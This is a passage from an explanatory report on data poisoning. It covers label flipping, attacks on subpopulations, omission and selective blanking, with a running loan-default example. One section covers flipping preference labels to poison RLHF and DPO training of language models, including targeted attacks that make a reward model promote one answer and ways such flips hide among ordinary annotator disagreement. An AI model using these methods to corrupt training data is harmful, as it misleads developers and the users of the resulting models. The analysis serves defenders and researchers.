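| Breastcancer (tumour measurements) | 455 | 95.0% | 2.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Banknote (genuine and forged notes) | 1,097 | 100.0% | 1.4 points | 10.3 points |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 1,600 | 85.6% | 3.5 points | 11.6 points |
| Yeast (location of proteins in cells) | 713 | 65.8% | −0.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Average of all ten | 455 to 1,600 | 87.3% | 1.0 point | 7.6 points |

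Flips chosen by FALFA lowered accuracy nearly eight times as much as the same number of random flips. The exception is Yeast, where the loss of 2.3 points varied by 4.6 points between repetitions, so it may not be a real effect. The model trained on clean labels was only about two-thirds accurate on Yeast, so it had less accuracy to lose before it reached the level of guessing.

An SVM lost 7.4 points on average under the older ALFA attack, about the same as the loss under FALFA. Because the two attacks targeted different kinds of model, these averages do not show which one chooses more damaging flips. FALFA's clearer advantage is speed. On the slowest dataset, it took 22 seconds on a desktop computer, while ALFA took nearly seven minutes. An attacker with a table of a few thousand loans would not need expensive equipment.

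Chang and colleagues also compared training accuracy with test accuracy. Under random flips the two fell at similar rates, because the network could not find a pattern in the errors. Under ALFA and FALFA the flipped labels were easier to fit, and on Yeast training accuracy even rose as the flip rate increased. A lender that sees high training accuracy might therefore conclude that default is easy to predict, when the accuracy is high because an attacker changed the labels.

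In most of these datasets, the two classes are about equally common, whereas only 10% of the loans in the loan table ended in default. With a budget of 10%, an attacker could relabel all 600 defaults in the lender's training set as "repaid". The resulting model would flag nobody, like the useless model in the earlier table of metrics, but would still have an accuracy of 90%. Losses of accuracy on balanced data are therefore a poor guide to how much flips would harm the lender.

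### Flips that change during training

An attacker who can watch training has more power. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study an attacker who sees the model's current parameters in every epoch (a pass through the data) and then chooses new flips. They trained logistic regression, which predicts a class from a weighted sum of the attributes, to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

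In each epoch, training calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker flips labels to make this gradient point as far as possible from the one that correct labels would give. In logistic regression, each label contributes separately to the gradient, so the attacker can score labels one by one by their effect on the gradient, but not by their effect on the finished model.

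El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi varied how much of the data an attacker could edit and what share of the labels in that portion the attacker could flip. With access to less than 25% of the data and what they call a modest flipping budget, the attacker kept the model from doing better than guessing. For the same total number of flips, wider access did more damage. An attacker who can choose which 300 of 3,000 labels to flip has better options than one who must flip all 300 labels in a small batch.

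The paper describes this as the first evidence that label flips alone can make a model unusable. Whether it is the first depends on how much damage counts as "unusable", since ALFA had already degraded SVMs 13 years earlier. The paper gives most of its results as graphs. It does not include random flips for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the choice of which labels to flip. The selection rule can also pick records that already have the label the attacker wants, so a better rule might do more harm with the same budget.

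They suggest that the overall share of corrupted labels matters more than the specific pattern of flips, which conflicts with the loan example. But they compared two optimized patterns, one that does as much damage as possible and one that steers the model towards parameters chosen by the attacker. This comparison gives little evidence about how the effects of chosen flips differ from those of random ones. They also regard accuracy differences of about 0.2 between the two attacks as modest, although that is 20 percentage points.

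The lender's labels don't change during training, so an attacker would have to choose one set of flips in advance. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack applies to systems that collect new data from many participants in every round, so its results probably overstate the risk to a fixed dataset like the lender's.

### The fall from 97% to 29%

In *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023) trained a neural network to recognize attacks in network traffic. They flipped the labels of 10% to 70% of the records, chosen at random within each class. On both datasets, accuracy fell from about 97% to 29% with 70% of labels flipped.

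When there are two classes, a model trained on mostly wrong labels learns the opposite of the truth. In the formula for *q*, a flip rate of 70% makes the factor (1 − 2*r*) negative, so every majority reverses. A group in which 90% of borrowers repaid would appear in the file with 34% repaid. The model would predict default for this group and be right 10% of the time. A two-class model that scored 98% with correct training labels would score close to 2% after enough random flips. Its accuracy would stay high until the flip rate approached 50%, then fall sharply.

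The intrusion data have 15 classes, one for normal traffic and 14 for attacks, so this explanation does not apply. Mohammadian and colleagues changed each selected label to any of the other 14. If they spread the changes evenly, a flip rate of 70% leaves 30% of a class with its true label and gives each wrong label only 5%. The true label is still by far the most common, so a model that predicts the most common label should score well on correct test labels.

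The reported scores instead follow a simple rule. The table uses their results for the CIC-IDS2017 dataset with 20% malicious traffic.

| Flip rate | Reported accuracy | Clean accuracy × share of labels left unflipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| 70% | 29.2% | 29.3% |

We would expect the values in the last column if the test labels were flipped at the same rate and the model still recognized the true classes, because each flipped test label would make a correct prediction look like an error. Mohammadian and colleagues describe an attack on the training set but do not state that the test labels stayed correct.

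Their recall figures support the same conclusion. With only 10% of labels flipped, recall averaged over the 15 classes fell from 88% to 38%. The full dataset has 2.3 million records of normal traffic but only 11 of the Heartbleed attack. Flipping a tenth of all the labels would add about 20,000 false Heartbleed records to those 11. If the test set contained such records, even a model that recognized every true class would have an average recall of about 33%, close to the reported 38%.

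The fall to 29% is probably mostly an effect of wrong test labels, so it is not a reliable measure of the damage that 70% random flips do to a model. Memorization could also produce the pattern in the table, because a model that copied the label of the most similar training record would be wrong in proportion to the flip rate, even on correct test labels. But this network has only about 89,000 parameters and the full dataset has 2.8 million records, so it could hardly have memorized that many random errors.

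### Which models memorize flipped labels

A model memorizes a flipped label if it repeats the error for similar new cases, and averages the error out if correctly labelled neighbours outvote the flipped label. The nearest-neighbour method can do either. Suppose that all borrowers in some part of the table repaid, but 20% of their labels are randomly wrong. A model that copies the single nearest label is wrong 20% of the time, while one that takes a majority vote of the nearest 15 is wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

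Decision trees can behave either way too. A tree splits the data by attributes into smaller and smaller groups, ending in leaves. If nothing limits its growth, it can make a leaf for a single flipped loan and then predict the wrong outcome for any new loan that falls in that leaf. A minimum leaf size prevents this. A random forest combines many trees grown on different samples of the data, which reduces the effect of any one tree's errors.

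Kone, Toutsop and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Internet of Things Systems*, flipped labels for a decision tree that separated normal from abnormal traffic. Accuracy fell from 98% without flips to 86%, 74%, 64%, 54% and 50% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. A tree that memorized every flip would score about 88%, 79%, 69%, 60% and 50% on correct test labels. If the test labels were flipped at the same rate, it would score about 81%, 67%, 58%, 52% and 50%. The reported results lie between these two series, and Kone and colleagues do not state whether the test labels were correct. They also selected rows by position, so the flips may not have been random if the table was sorted. The results are consistent with memorization but do not show how much of the fall memorization caused.

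Flipped labels affect logistic regression differently because it applies one set of weights to the whole table and cannot fit a single flipped loan separately. Flips scattered in both directions partly cancel out, but flips in one direction add up and can shift predictions for borrowers whose own labels are correct.

A large neural network has enough parameters to memorize many wrong labels, but it tends to learn patterns shared by many records before individual exceptions. Lu and colleagues took a training set of handwritten digits and added mislabelled images equal to 3% of its size. Logistic regression lost 1.52 points of accuracy, a three-layer neural network lost 0.05, and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, lost 0.01. The more flexible models could presumably fit the wrong labels without changing how they classified other images, although the experiment did not test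 this.

*Regularization* limits how closely a model may fit its training data, for example by setting a minimum leaf size or penalizing large weights. It helps against random flips because it reduces the influence of any single label. It does not help with the 40 borrowers in the loan example, because the attacker has reversed the majority label of the whole group. Stronger regularization might merge the 40 with 160 safer borrowers, of whom 16 defaulted. Even with every label correct, the combined group would have only 42 defaults among 200 loans, so the model would predict repayment for all of them and make the same error on the 40 that the attacker intended.

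More data also protects mainly against random flips. In a group of 400 borrowers with the same 65% default rate, random flips at 17.5% would almost never reverse the majority. A deliberate attacker would need 61 flips instead of seven, but that is a similar share of the group. However, when Lu and colleagues kept the share of added records at 3%, two older attacks did less damage to models trained on larger sets of digit images. Those attacks altered images as well as labels, so the result may not hold for flips alone.

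### Flips concentrated in one group

An attacker who wants to avoid detection can concentrate the flips on one kind of borrower. Seasonal workers, for example, account for only 40 of the 2,000 test records. If flips reduce the model's accuracy for this group from 70% to 30%, the model gets 16 more test loans wrong, and its overall accuracy falls from 89.9% to 89.1%. That drop is smaller than the margin of error for a test set of this size, about 1.3 points, so the lender would have no reason to suspect anything.

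Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this idea on tabular data, photographs and film reviews. They measured the loss of accuracy separately for the chosen group and for the rest of the data. Their attacker never sees the training set or the model, but has other data of the same kind. The attacker takes the chosen group's records from this data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set.

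One of their datasets, UCI Adult, contains census records for about 49,000 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For Black women whose education ended with high school, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7% after the attacker added two mislabelled records for each member of the group. In a related test with one added record per member, accuracy for people outside the five worst-hit groups fell by only 1.4 points on average.

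Adding a mislabelled record has a weaker effect than flipping an existing label, because a flip also removes a correct label. To reverse the prediction for the 40 borrowers, an attacker would have to add 13 false "repaid" records, giving 27 repaid loans against 26 defaults, but would have to flip only seven labels. An attacker who can edit the lender's file might therefore do the same damage with fewer changes than Jagielski and colleagues needed.

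Their largest figures need some caution, however, because they come from the worst-hit of many groups, most of them small. On UCI Adult, the worst loss for any group defined by education, race and gender was 47 points with one added record per member, but only 25 points with two. A larger attack should not do less damage, so these extremes must be partly due to chance.

The comparison between small and large models is more consistent. The next table shows the average accuracy loss in the five most affected groups, again with one added record per member.

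| Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Classify faces by gender | 13.2 points | 38.5 points |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | 2.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Recognize objects in photographs | 32.7 points | 61.6 points |

The two face models had the same structure, but training adjusted about 134 million parameters in the larger one and only the last layer, about 8,000 parameters, in the smaller one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more specific rules for each group. This would also explain why flexible models did so well in the digit experiment. They can confine the effect of wrong labels to a small part of the data, which protects overall accuracy when the errors are scattered but leaves a group's accuracy vulnerable when its own labels are wrong. A lender that chooses a larger model because it tolerates random errors may make a targeted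 attack easier.

Some groups are much harder to attack than others. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* describes attacks on 2,736 groups in UCI Adult, all made up of people with lower incomes. For each group, the attacker added records until a linear SVM misclassified at least half of its members. The original model had classified both divorced people in craft and repair jobs and people who had never married perfectly, but the attack took 281 records for the first group and 1,490 for the second.

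Groups tended to be harder to attack when getting them wrong required the model to change more for everyone else. Group size did not clearly predict the difficulty. In simpler, two-dimensional data, groups at the edge of a class were easy targets, while correctly labelled neighbours protected those in the middle. By the same logic, seasonal workers whose incomes and loan amounts resemble everyone else's would be fairly safe from an attack on a linear model. Those with unusual incomes or loan amounts would be easier to target, and the lender's random test set may contain only a few of them.

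## Flipped preference labels in language-model training

A reviewer can check a default label against the borrower's records, but developers of language models also train on labels based on opinions. Suppose the lender is building a chatbot, and it writes two answers to a borrower who asks what happens after a missed payment. Answer A explains the late fee and how to arrange a new payment date, while answer B only tells the borrower to pay on time. An annotator marks the better answer. The question, the two answers and the mark form one record of preference data, and the mark is the label. Flipping the label lists the rejected answer as the preferred one.

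In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

### How flips shrink the reward gap

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

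P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. Training fits the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If 90% of annotators prefer A, the gap between the scores is ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.2. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers the share recorded for A to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the learned gap to ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs.

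| Annotators who prefer A | Share recorded after 20% random flips | Gap from correct labels | Gap from flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A still scores higher in every row, but its lead shrinks most where the preference is clearest. An answer that nearly everyone rejects scores only slightly lower than one that 90% reject.

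The size of the gap matters because developers usually penalize the language model for drifting from its starting point. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds by 81, while a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by about 8. With the smaller gap, the chatbot still favours A but gives the unhelpful answer more often.

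### Experiments with random flips

Several experiments found that reward models keep most of their accuracy when some preference labels are flipped. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model kept at least 88% of its best accuracy. The lowest figure was 79%, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic's annotators compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

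These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a model trained on clean labels is 65% accurate, guessing would reach 77% of that accuracy, so the worst result may be close to chance. Most of the other results are well above it. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected from the Bradley-Terry calculation.

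Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this shrinkage on HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the 160,800 training pairs lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter reward model by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% for this model and about 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Under the formula, the gap for a pair with a 90% preference halves at about 19%.

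Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, where random swaps leave no information in the labels. Even at that rate, the corrupted model's scores for its own choices kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement.

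Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how flipped labels affect the language model itself. They used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters to summarize posts and answer users. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so they knew the exact flip rate. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts for which the trained model's answer beat that of its starting version. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at a flip rate of 45%, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse than its starting version.

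Two papers also report robustness to label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% random labels and to 75.7% with 50%. With entirely random labels it scored 53%, close to random guessing, which suggests that the experiment replaced labels rather than reversing them. Some replacements are correct by chance, so the 50% condition contains far fewer wrong labels than a 50% flip rate would produce. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its predicted scaling trend persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, although noisy training may need more comparisons to show the trend clearly.

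### Flips that follow a pattern

Flips can also depend on a visible property of the answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on answer length, using HH-RLHF and a 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO. The table shows how accurately the model distinguished preferred from rejected answers.

| Flip rate | Random flips | Length-dependent flips |
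|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels based on length lowered accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. Accuracy does not fall steadily in either column, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the gap between the columns at 10% is much larger. Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed to tolerate noisy labels, still reached 62.1% with 10% length-dependent flips but fell to 49.2%, no better than guessing, at 20%. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip also depended on the pair, and accuracy dropped sharply as the flip rate rose, with DPO among the most sensitive methods.

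Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate. The errors were either uniformly random or more common when two answers had similar scores. None of the three types was deliberately tied to a simple property such as length, which may explain the disagreement.

It is less clear whether flips do more harm on close pairs or clear ones. Wu swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs and counted how often the small reward model then ranked test pairs differently from its clean version. The rankings differed on about 20% of test pairs after random swaps, 23% after swaps of the clearest pairs and 40% after swaps of the closest ones. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair conflicts more with the model's prediction and so changes its parameters more.

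Other researchers have improved models by reversing labels on pairs with weak preferences. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reversing the 20% of labels with the lowest measured preference strength improved the reward model. In *RLTHF* (2025), reversing the labels that conflicted with a model's output, 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summarization dataset, improved DPO results. Many of those labels were probably mistakes, so reversing them repaired the data. A low score gap can mean that the two responses are close in quality or that the annotator made an error, and reversing the label has opposite effects in the two cases.

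### Flips that promote one answer

An attacker can make a model favour one particular answer with a small number of flips, because the flips are concentrated on a few similar pairs. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to promote the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. Their simplest method flipped pairs in which the losing answer resembled this target. On a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a dataset of 30,000 question-answer pairs labelled for harmfulness, this method reached a 100% success rate by flipping 0.3% of the labels, and accuracy on test pairs hardly changed.

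The effect carried over to the language model. For a randomly chosen target, a model trained with RLHF selected the target answer less than 1% of the time without an attack. That rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5% flipped.

The 0.3% figure comes from a single run and depends on the dataset. Many pairs in it contain identical answers, so a few flips can affect much of what the reward model learns about a target. On Amazon product ratings, the best attack succeeded 60–70% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and needed 5% to reach 100%, while a linear reward model needed 10%. In two of three simulated robot tasks, the attack succeeded only slightly more than half the time even with 10% of labels flipped. A dataset with few repeated answers is probably harder to attack than the 0.3% figure suggests.

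Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* how an attacker could choose which labels to flip before training begins. They study log-linear DPO, a simplified version in which a fixed set of features describes each answer. If A is the correct choice and *p* is the model's current probability that A beats B, the correct label pushes the parameters towards A with strength 1 − *p*, and a flipped label pushes them towards B with strength *p*. Because the pushes are in opposite directions, the difference between them is always 1, whatever the model has learned. Each flip therefore changes the gradient by a known amount, and the attacker only needs a set of flips whose changes add up to the desired result.

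The same reasoning can help a defender, because for some targets Yang and colleagues can certify that no choice of *K* flips will achieve the attacker's aim. These certificates do not directly apply to full language models, because their internal features change during training.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the number of flips an attacker needs. It also shows how to remove unnecessary flips from an existing attack without weakening it. The reduction is largest when the reward model has few features compared with the number of preference pairs, presumably because many different sets of flips then have the same effect.

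In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3–5% of the preference pairs used to train 22 language models and found that larger models were not consistently more resistant to the attacks. The attacks relied on a trigger phrase, so the results do not measure the effect of flipped labels alone.

### Honest disagreement hides flips

People can't check a document to find out which of two polite answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. Most disagreements came from unclear questions or from taste, such as how long an answer should be. Standard reward models still learned a decisive preference for one answer in many of the disputed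 pairs.

A few flipped labels are easy to miss because annotators often disagree anyway. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73% between annotators on general instruction tasks. If an attacker flips 3% of one annotator's labels at random, agreement with a second annotator falls to about 71.6%. The lender would need about 4,000 pairs judged by both annotators to estimate agreement to within 1.4 points, the size of that drop. Even then, a harder batch of questions could have caused the drop.

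A curator cannot determine how many preference labels are wrong from a published noise rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, but notes that preferences are subjective. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators answer without a stable preference. If so, those answers have no true label for a flip to reverse. Experiments that report results at "0% flips" start from data with an unknown amount of error and disagreement.

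Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose the swaps either. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and many wrote a justification for the answer they had rejected. The page showed only one answer at that point, so a reviewer who sees both might do better.

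Large accidental errors can also go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People discovered the bug only by inspecting records by hand, months after the dataset's release.

Label errors also distort evaluation, because developers commonly score a reward model on held-out pairs labelled by the same annotators. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that is right about 90% of pairs scores 70% and one that is right about 80% scores 65%, which halves the difference between them. If the annotators systematically favour long answers, a model scores higher by copying that bias. Wu and colleagues point out that people can easily attribute a fall in accuracy to disagreement, so even a drop of more than 10 points may not make preference data look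 suspicious.

A public benchmark such as RewardBench avoids using the same annotators, but it may not contain the kinds of questions the lender's borrowers ask. The lender can write its own test pairs in which one answer misstates the late fee or the payment date. Reviewers can check those labels against the loan contract, whatever style of answer they prefer.

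## How removed attributes change a trained model

A model trained on flipped labels learns something false about particular records. Removing attributes leaves every remaining value and label true, so the harm comes from losing information the model could have used, or from records that are misleading because others are missing. As before, suppose the lender tests its model on complete and correct data.

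### Removing a column

Suppose 20% of borrowers have three or more earlier missed payments, and 30% of them default, compared with 5% of everyone else. The overall default rate is then 10%. A model that uses only this attribute has an AUC of 0.72. Without the attribute, the model gives every borrower the same 10% risk, and its AUC falls to 0.50.

Suppose the table also shows which borrowers received a warning letter. If the lender sent letters to all borrowers with three missed payments and to nobody else, the letter column replaces the deleted one perfectly and the AUC stays at 0.72. If the lender sent letters to only a random half of those borrowers, the AUC is 0.61. The drop in AUC therefore depends on how well the remaining columns predict the deleted one.

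For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the attributes, a formula gives the exact cost in a large dataset:

increase in average squared error = *b*² × Var(*x*) × (1 − *R*²)

Here *b* is the weight of the deleted attribute *x* in the full model, Var(*x*) is its variance, and *R*² is the share of that variance that the other columns can predict. If *R*² is 0.9, deleting the column raises the squared error by a tenth as much as it would if the other columns could not predict it at all. If two columns hold the same information, deleting either one barely raises the error, but deleting both can raise it a lot. A lender that measures the importance of columns by deleting them one at a time would miss this combined effect.

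In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, a paper mainly about selective blanking, Koyuncu and colleagues fitted linear or logistic regression to four public datasets, with and without one attribute. For the last two datasets, the table shows a normalized squared error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Deleted attribute | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | Whether a wine is good | Alcohol | 72.4% accuracy | 72.2% accuracy |
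| German credit | Whether a borrower is a good risk | Installment rate | 80% accuracy | 78% accuracy |
| Diabetes | How far the disease progresses | Sex | 0.541 error | 0.557 error |
| California housing | House values in a district | Median income | 0.424 error | 0.594 error |

All four attributes were highly statistically significant, meaning there was strong evidence that their weights were not zero, but removing them made only the housing model much worse. The evidence for alcohol was overwhelming, yet removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, presumably because the other ten chemical measurements carry much of the same information. The German credit test set had only 100 loans, so the drop there amounts to two loans and could be due to chance.

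Deleting a column also changes the weights of the others, because they partly stand in for it. In the housing model, deleting the income column changed the weight for the average number of rooms from −0.12 to 0.35, and the weight for bedrooms from 0.78 to −1.43. Districts with larger houses tend to have richer residents, so the number of rooms probably served as a sign of income. An analyst who used the weights to explain house prices would reach opposite conclusions about rooms with and without the income column.

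### Removing a group

If someone deletes all seasonal workers from the training file, the model still produces a risk score for any seasonal worker who applies. Predicting for cases unlike any in the training data is called extrapolation, and the result depends on the type of model. Logistic regression has no weight for "seasonal", so it usually scores the applicant as if they were in the software's baseline employment category. A decision tree puts the applicant in a leaf built from other borrowers. A nearest-neighbour model bases its score on the outcomes of the most similar salaried or contract workers.

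A model trained without seasonal workers can still predict their defaults accurately if they repay loans much as other people do. Suppose that 8% of salaried borrowers with an income of $30,000 default, and the model applies this rate to seasonal workers with the same income. If their true rate is also 8%, the prediction is correct. If it is 25%, the lender will lose money on these loans, and if it is 3%, the lender will turn away or overcharge good customers. An attacker who deletes a whole group therefore cannot choose the direction of the error, which depends on the borrowers who remain. A test set from the same file will not reveal the error because it has no seasonal workers either.

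Language models have a similar weakness. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of several partners building a legal model together, one of whom withholds every document about a particular statute. According to the paper, the model is likely to answer "I don't know" more often on that subject or make more mistakes, rather than pick up new harmful behaviour. A credit model normally can't answer "I don't know", so it will give a seasonal worker a score that looks as precise as any other.

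An attacker can control the direction of the error by deleting only the group members with a particular label. In the earlier example, 26 of the 40 self-employed borrowers defaulted and 14 repaid. Deleting 13 of the defaults leaves 13 defaults and 14 repaid loans, so the model predicts repayment for every borrower like them. Flipping only seven labels would have the same effect, but the 27 records left after the deletions are all genuine.

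*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021) is an early study of this method. The same researchers had published a narrower version in 2020, which covered only two-class tasks and attackers who know the victim's model. They believed it was the only earlier attack that relied on omission alone. In the 2021 study, the attacker has one target, such as a particular applicant, and deletes records that resemble it and have its correct label. Most of the similar records that remain then have a label that is wrong for the target.

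The paper also proves, for a simplified theory of learning, why overall accuracy hardly changes. If the attacker removes all records of one class from the area around the target, any learning program that does well on the remaining data must assign most of that area to the other class. This raises the overall error rate by at most the share of cases that lie in that area and belong to the deleted class. In the loan example, these are the 26 defaults, or 0.4% of the 6,000 training records.

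In most experiments, the attacker deleted 20 of 400 records and the researchers repeated each test 50 times. The table shows how often the model misclassified the target. In the first column of results, the attacker knew the model's exact settings. In the second, the attacker did not know them and removed the target's nearest neighbours.

| Data | Model | Settings known | Settings unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
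| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 100% | 45% |
| Artificial points | Neural network | 88% | 65% |
| Artificial points | Support vector machine | 87% | 48% |
| Artificial points | Decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| Artificial points | Naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |

Knowing the settings helped in every case except the decision tree, where the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Naive Bayes, which summarizes each class by its averages and spread, was the hardest to fool on the artificial points, probably because 20 deletions barely change those summaries. But on digits, the nearest-neighbour attack fooled it 80% of the time.

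The attack succeeded much less often on a harder task, working 14% to 25% of the time with 2,500 photographs in ten classes and three networks whose settings the attacker did not know. That was still higher than the 8.5% average for other poisoning attacks on two of the same networks in the published benchmark. According to the paper, a victim who knows how many records there should be may notice the deletions.

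### Blanking selected values

Selective blanking can have the same effect as deleting records, even though all the records are still in the file. Suppose the lender looks at 100 past applicants. Of the 50 with low incomes, 20 defaulted (40%), and of the 50 with high incomes, 5 defaulted (10%). An attacker blanks the income of 15 low-income defaulters. If the lender then drops every incomplete row, 35 low-income applicants remain, of whom 5 defaulted, so their default rate appears to be 14%, close to the 10% for high-income applicants.

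Blanking 15 low-income applicants at random would remove about six defaulters and nine people who repaid, leaving 14 defaults among 35 applicants, which is still 40%. Random blanks make the estimate less precise but don't change it on average. If the attacker blanked 17 defaulters instead of 15, 3 of the remaining 33 applicants would be defaulters, or 9%, and low-income applicants would look slightly safer than high-income ones.

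The lender could also fill in the missing incomes. Suppose every low income is $20,000 and every high income is $60,000. Mean imputation replaces each missing income with the average of the visible incomes, about $43,500. Regression imputation predicts each one from other columns, such as loan amount. Suppose it predicts $30,000 for the 15 defaulters, which is closer to their true incomes. The next table shows the default rates that linear regression on income alone would then predict.

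| Treatment of the 15 blanks | Predicted rate, low income | Predicted rate, high income |
|---|---|---|
| No values blanked | 40% | 10% |
| Drop incomplete rows | 14% | 10% |
| Mean imputation | 28% | 23% |
| Regression imputation | 36% | 15% |

Dropping rows and mean imputation both shrink the gap between the groups from 30 points to about 4, but they cause different mistakes. Dropping rows removes 15 of the 25 defaults, so the lender underestimates its overall default risk. Mean imputation keeps them, so the overall rate stays at 25%, but the model predicts nearly the same risk for everyone. Regression imputation does best here because loan amount helps predict income. If no other column did, it would fill in values close to the mean.

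Some analysts add a column that records whether income was blank. In this case, all 15 people with a blank income defaulted, so with that column the model would learn to predict default whenever income is blank. It would then reject honest applicants who had just skipped the question.

### Hiding a relationship with few blanks

Koyuncu and colleagues call deliberate blanking of this kind adversarial missingness. They first studied it for causal models, which describe how some variables influence others. *Deception by Omission* considers an attacker who wants an analyst to overlook a causal link. The attacker tries to hide few values, because an analyst might reject a file with too many gaps. The false model must also resemble the true one closely enough to get past an auditor who may have independent data. The attacker therefore blanks values so that the remaining values look like a fair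 sample from a world without the link.

*Exploiting the Data Gap* applies the idea to ordinary prediction. As with label flipping, the attacker has to solve two nested problems:

- Outer problem: choose a blanking rule *m* that minimizes distance(*w*(*m*), *w*\*) + *λ* × (share of values blanked).
- Inner problem: find *w*(*m*), the parameters that the lender's training will produce after it has dealt with the blanks.

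The target *w*\* is the model the attacker wants the lender to end up with, and *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about leaving few gaps. In the experiments, *w*\* was the best model that gave one chosen attribute a weight of zero, which is the model the lender would get if it removed that column. The attacker is therefore trying to get the effect of deleting the column while leaving most of its values in place.

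The rule *m* gives each record a probability of losing its value, because trying every possible set of blanks would take far too long. A small neural network calculates this probability from all the record's attributes and its label. The attacker can then improve the rule in small steps, much as in ordinary model training. Training the network took less than half an hour on a desktop processor.

The lender's way of handling blanks determines how the rule affects the model:

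- *Dropping incomplete rows* works, in a large dataset, like weighting each record by its chance of staying complete. In the loan example, 5 of the 20 low-income defaulters keep their incomes, so each defaulter counts a quarter as much as before.
- *Mean imputation* lets the attacker influence two things, namely which records receive the mean and what the mean is.
- *Regression imputation* learns to estimate missing values from the rows where the value is visible. The attacker's choice of rows distorts these estimates before the lender trains its main model.

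The paper illustrates the attack with a two-attribute classification problem. Hiding one attribute in 8.4% of the records and filling in the missing values with the mean lowered accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.1%, but the attribute now looked irrelevant, with a p-value of 0.688. A p-value is the probability of seeing a weight at least this far from zero if the attribute had no effect. Analysts usually want it below 0.05 before they conclude that the attribute has an effect.

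On the four public datasets, the attacker tried to make the attribute from the earlier table look irrelevant. The table below gives the share of that attribute's values that each version of the attack blanked.

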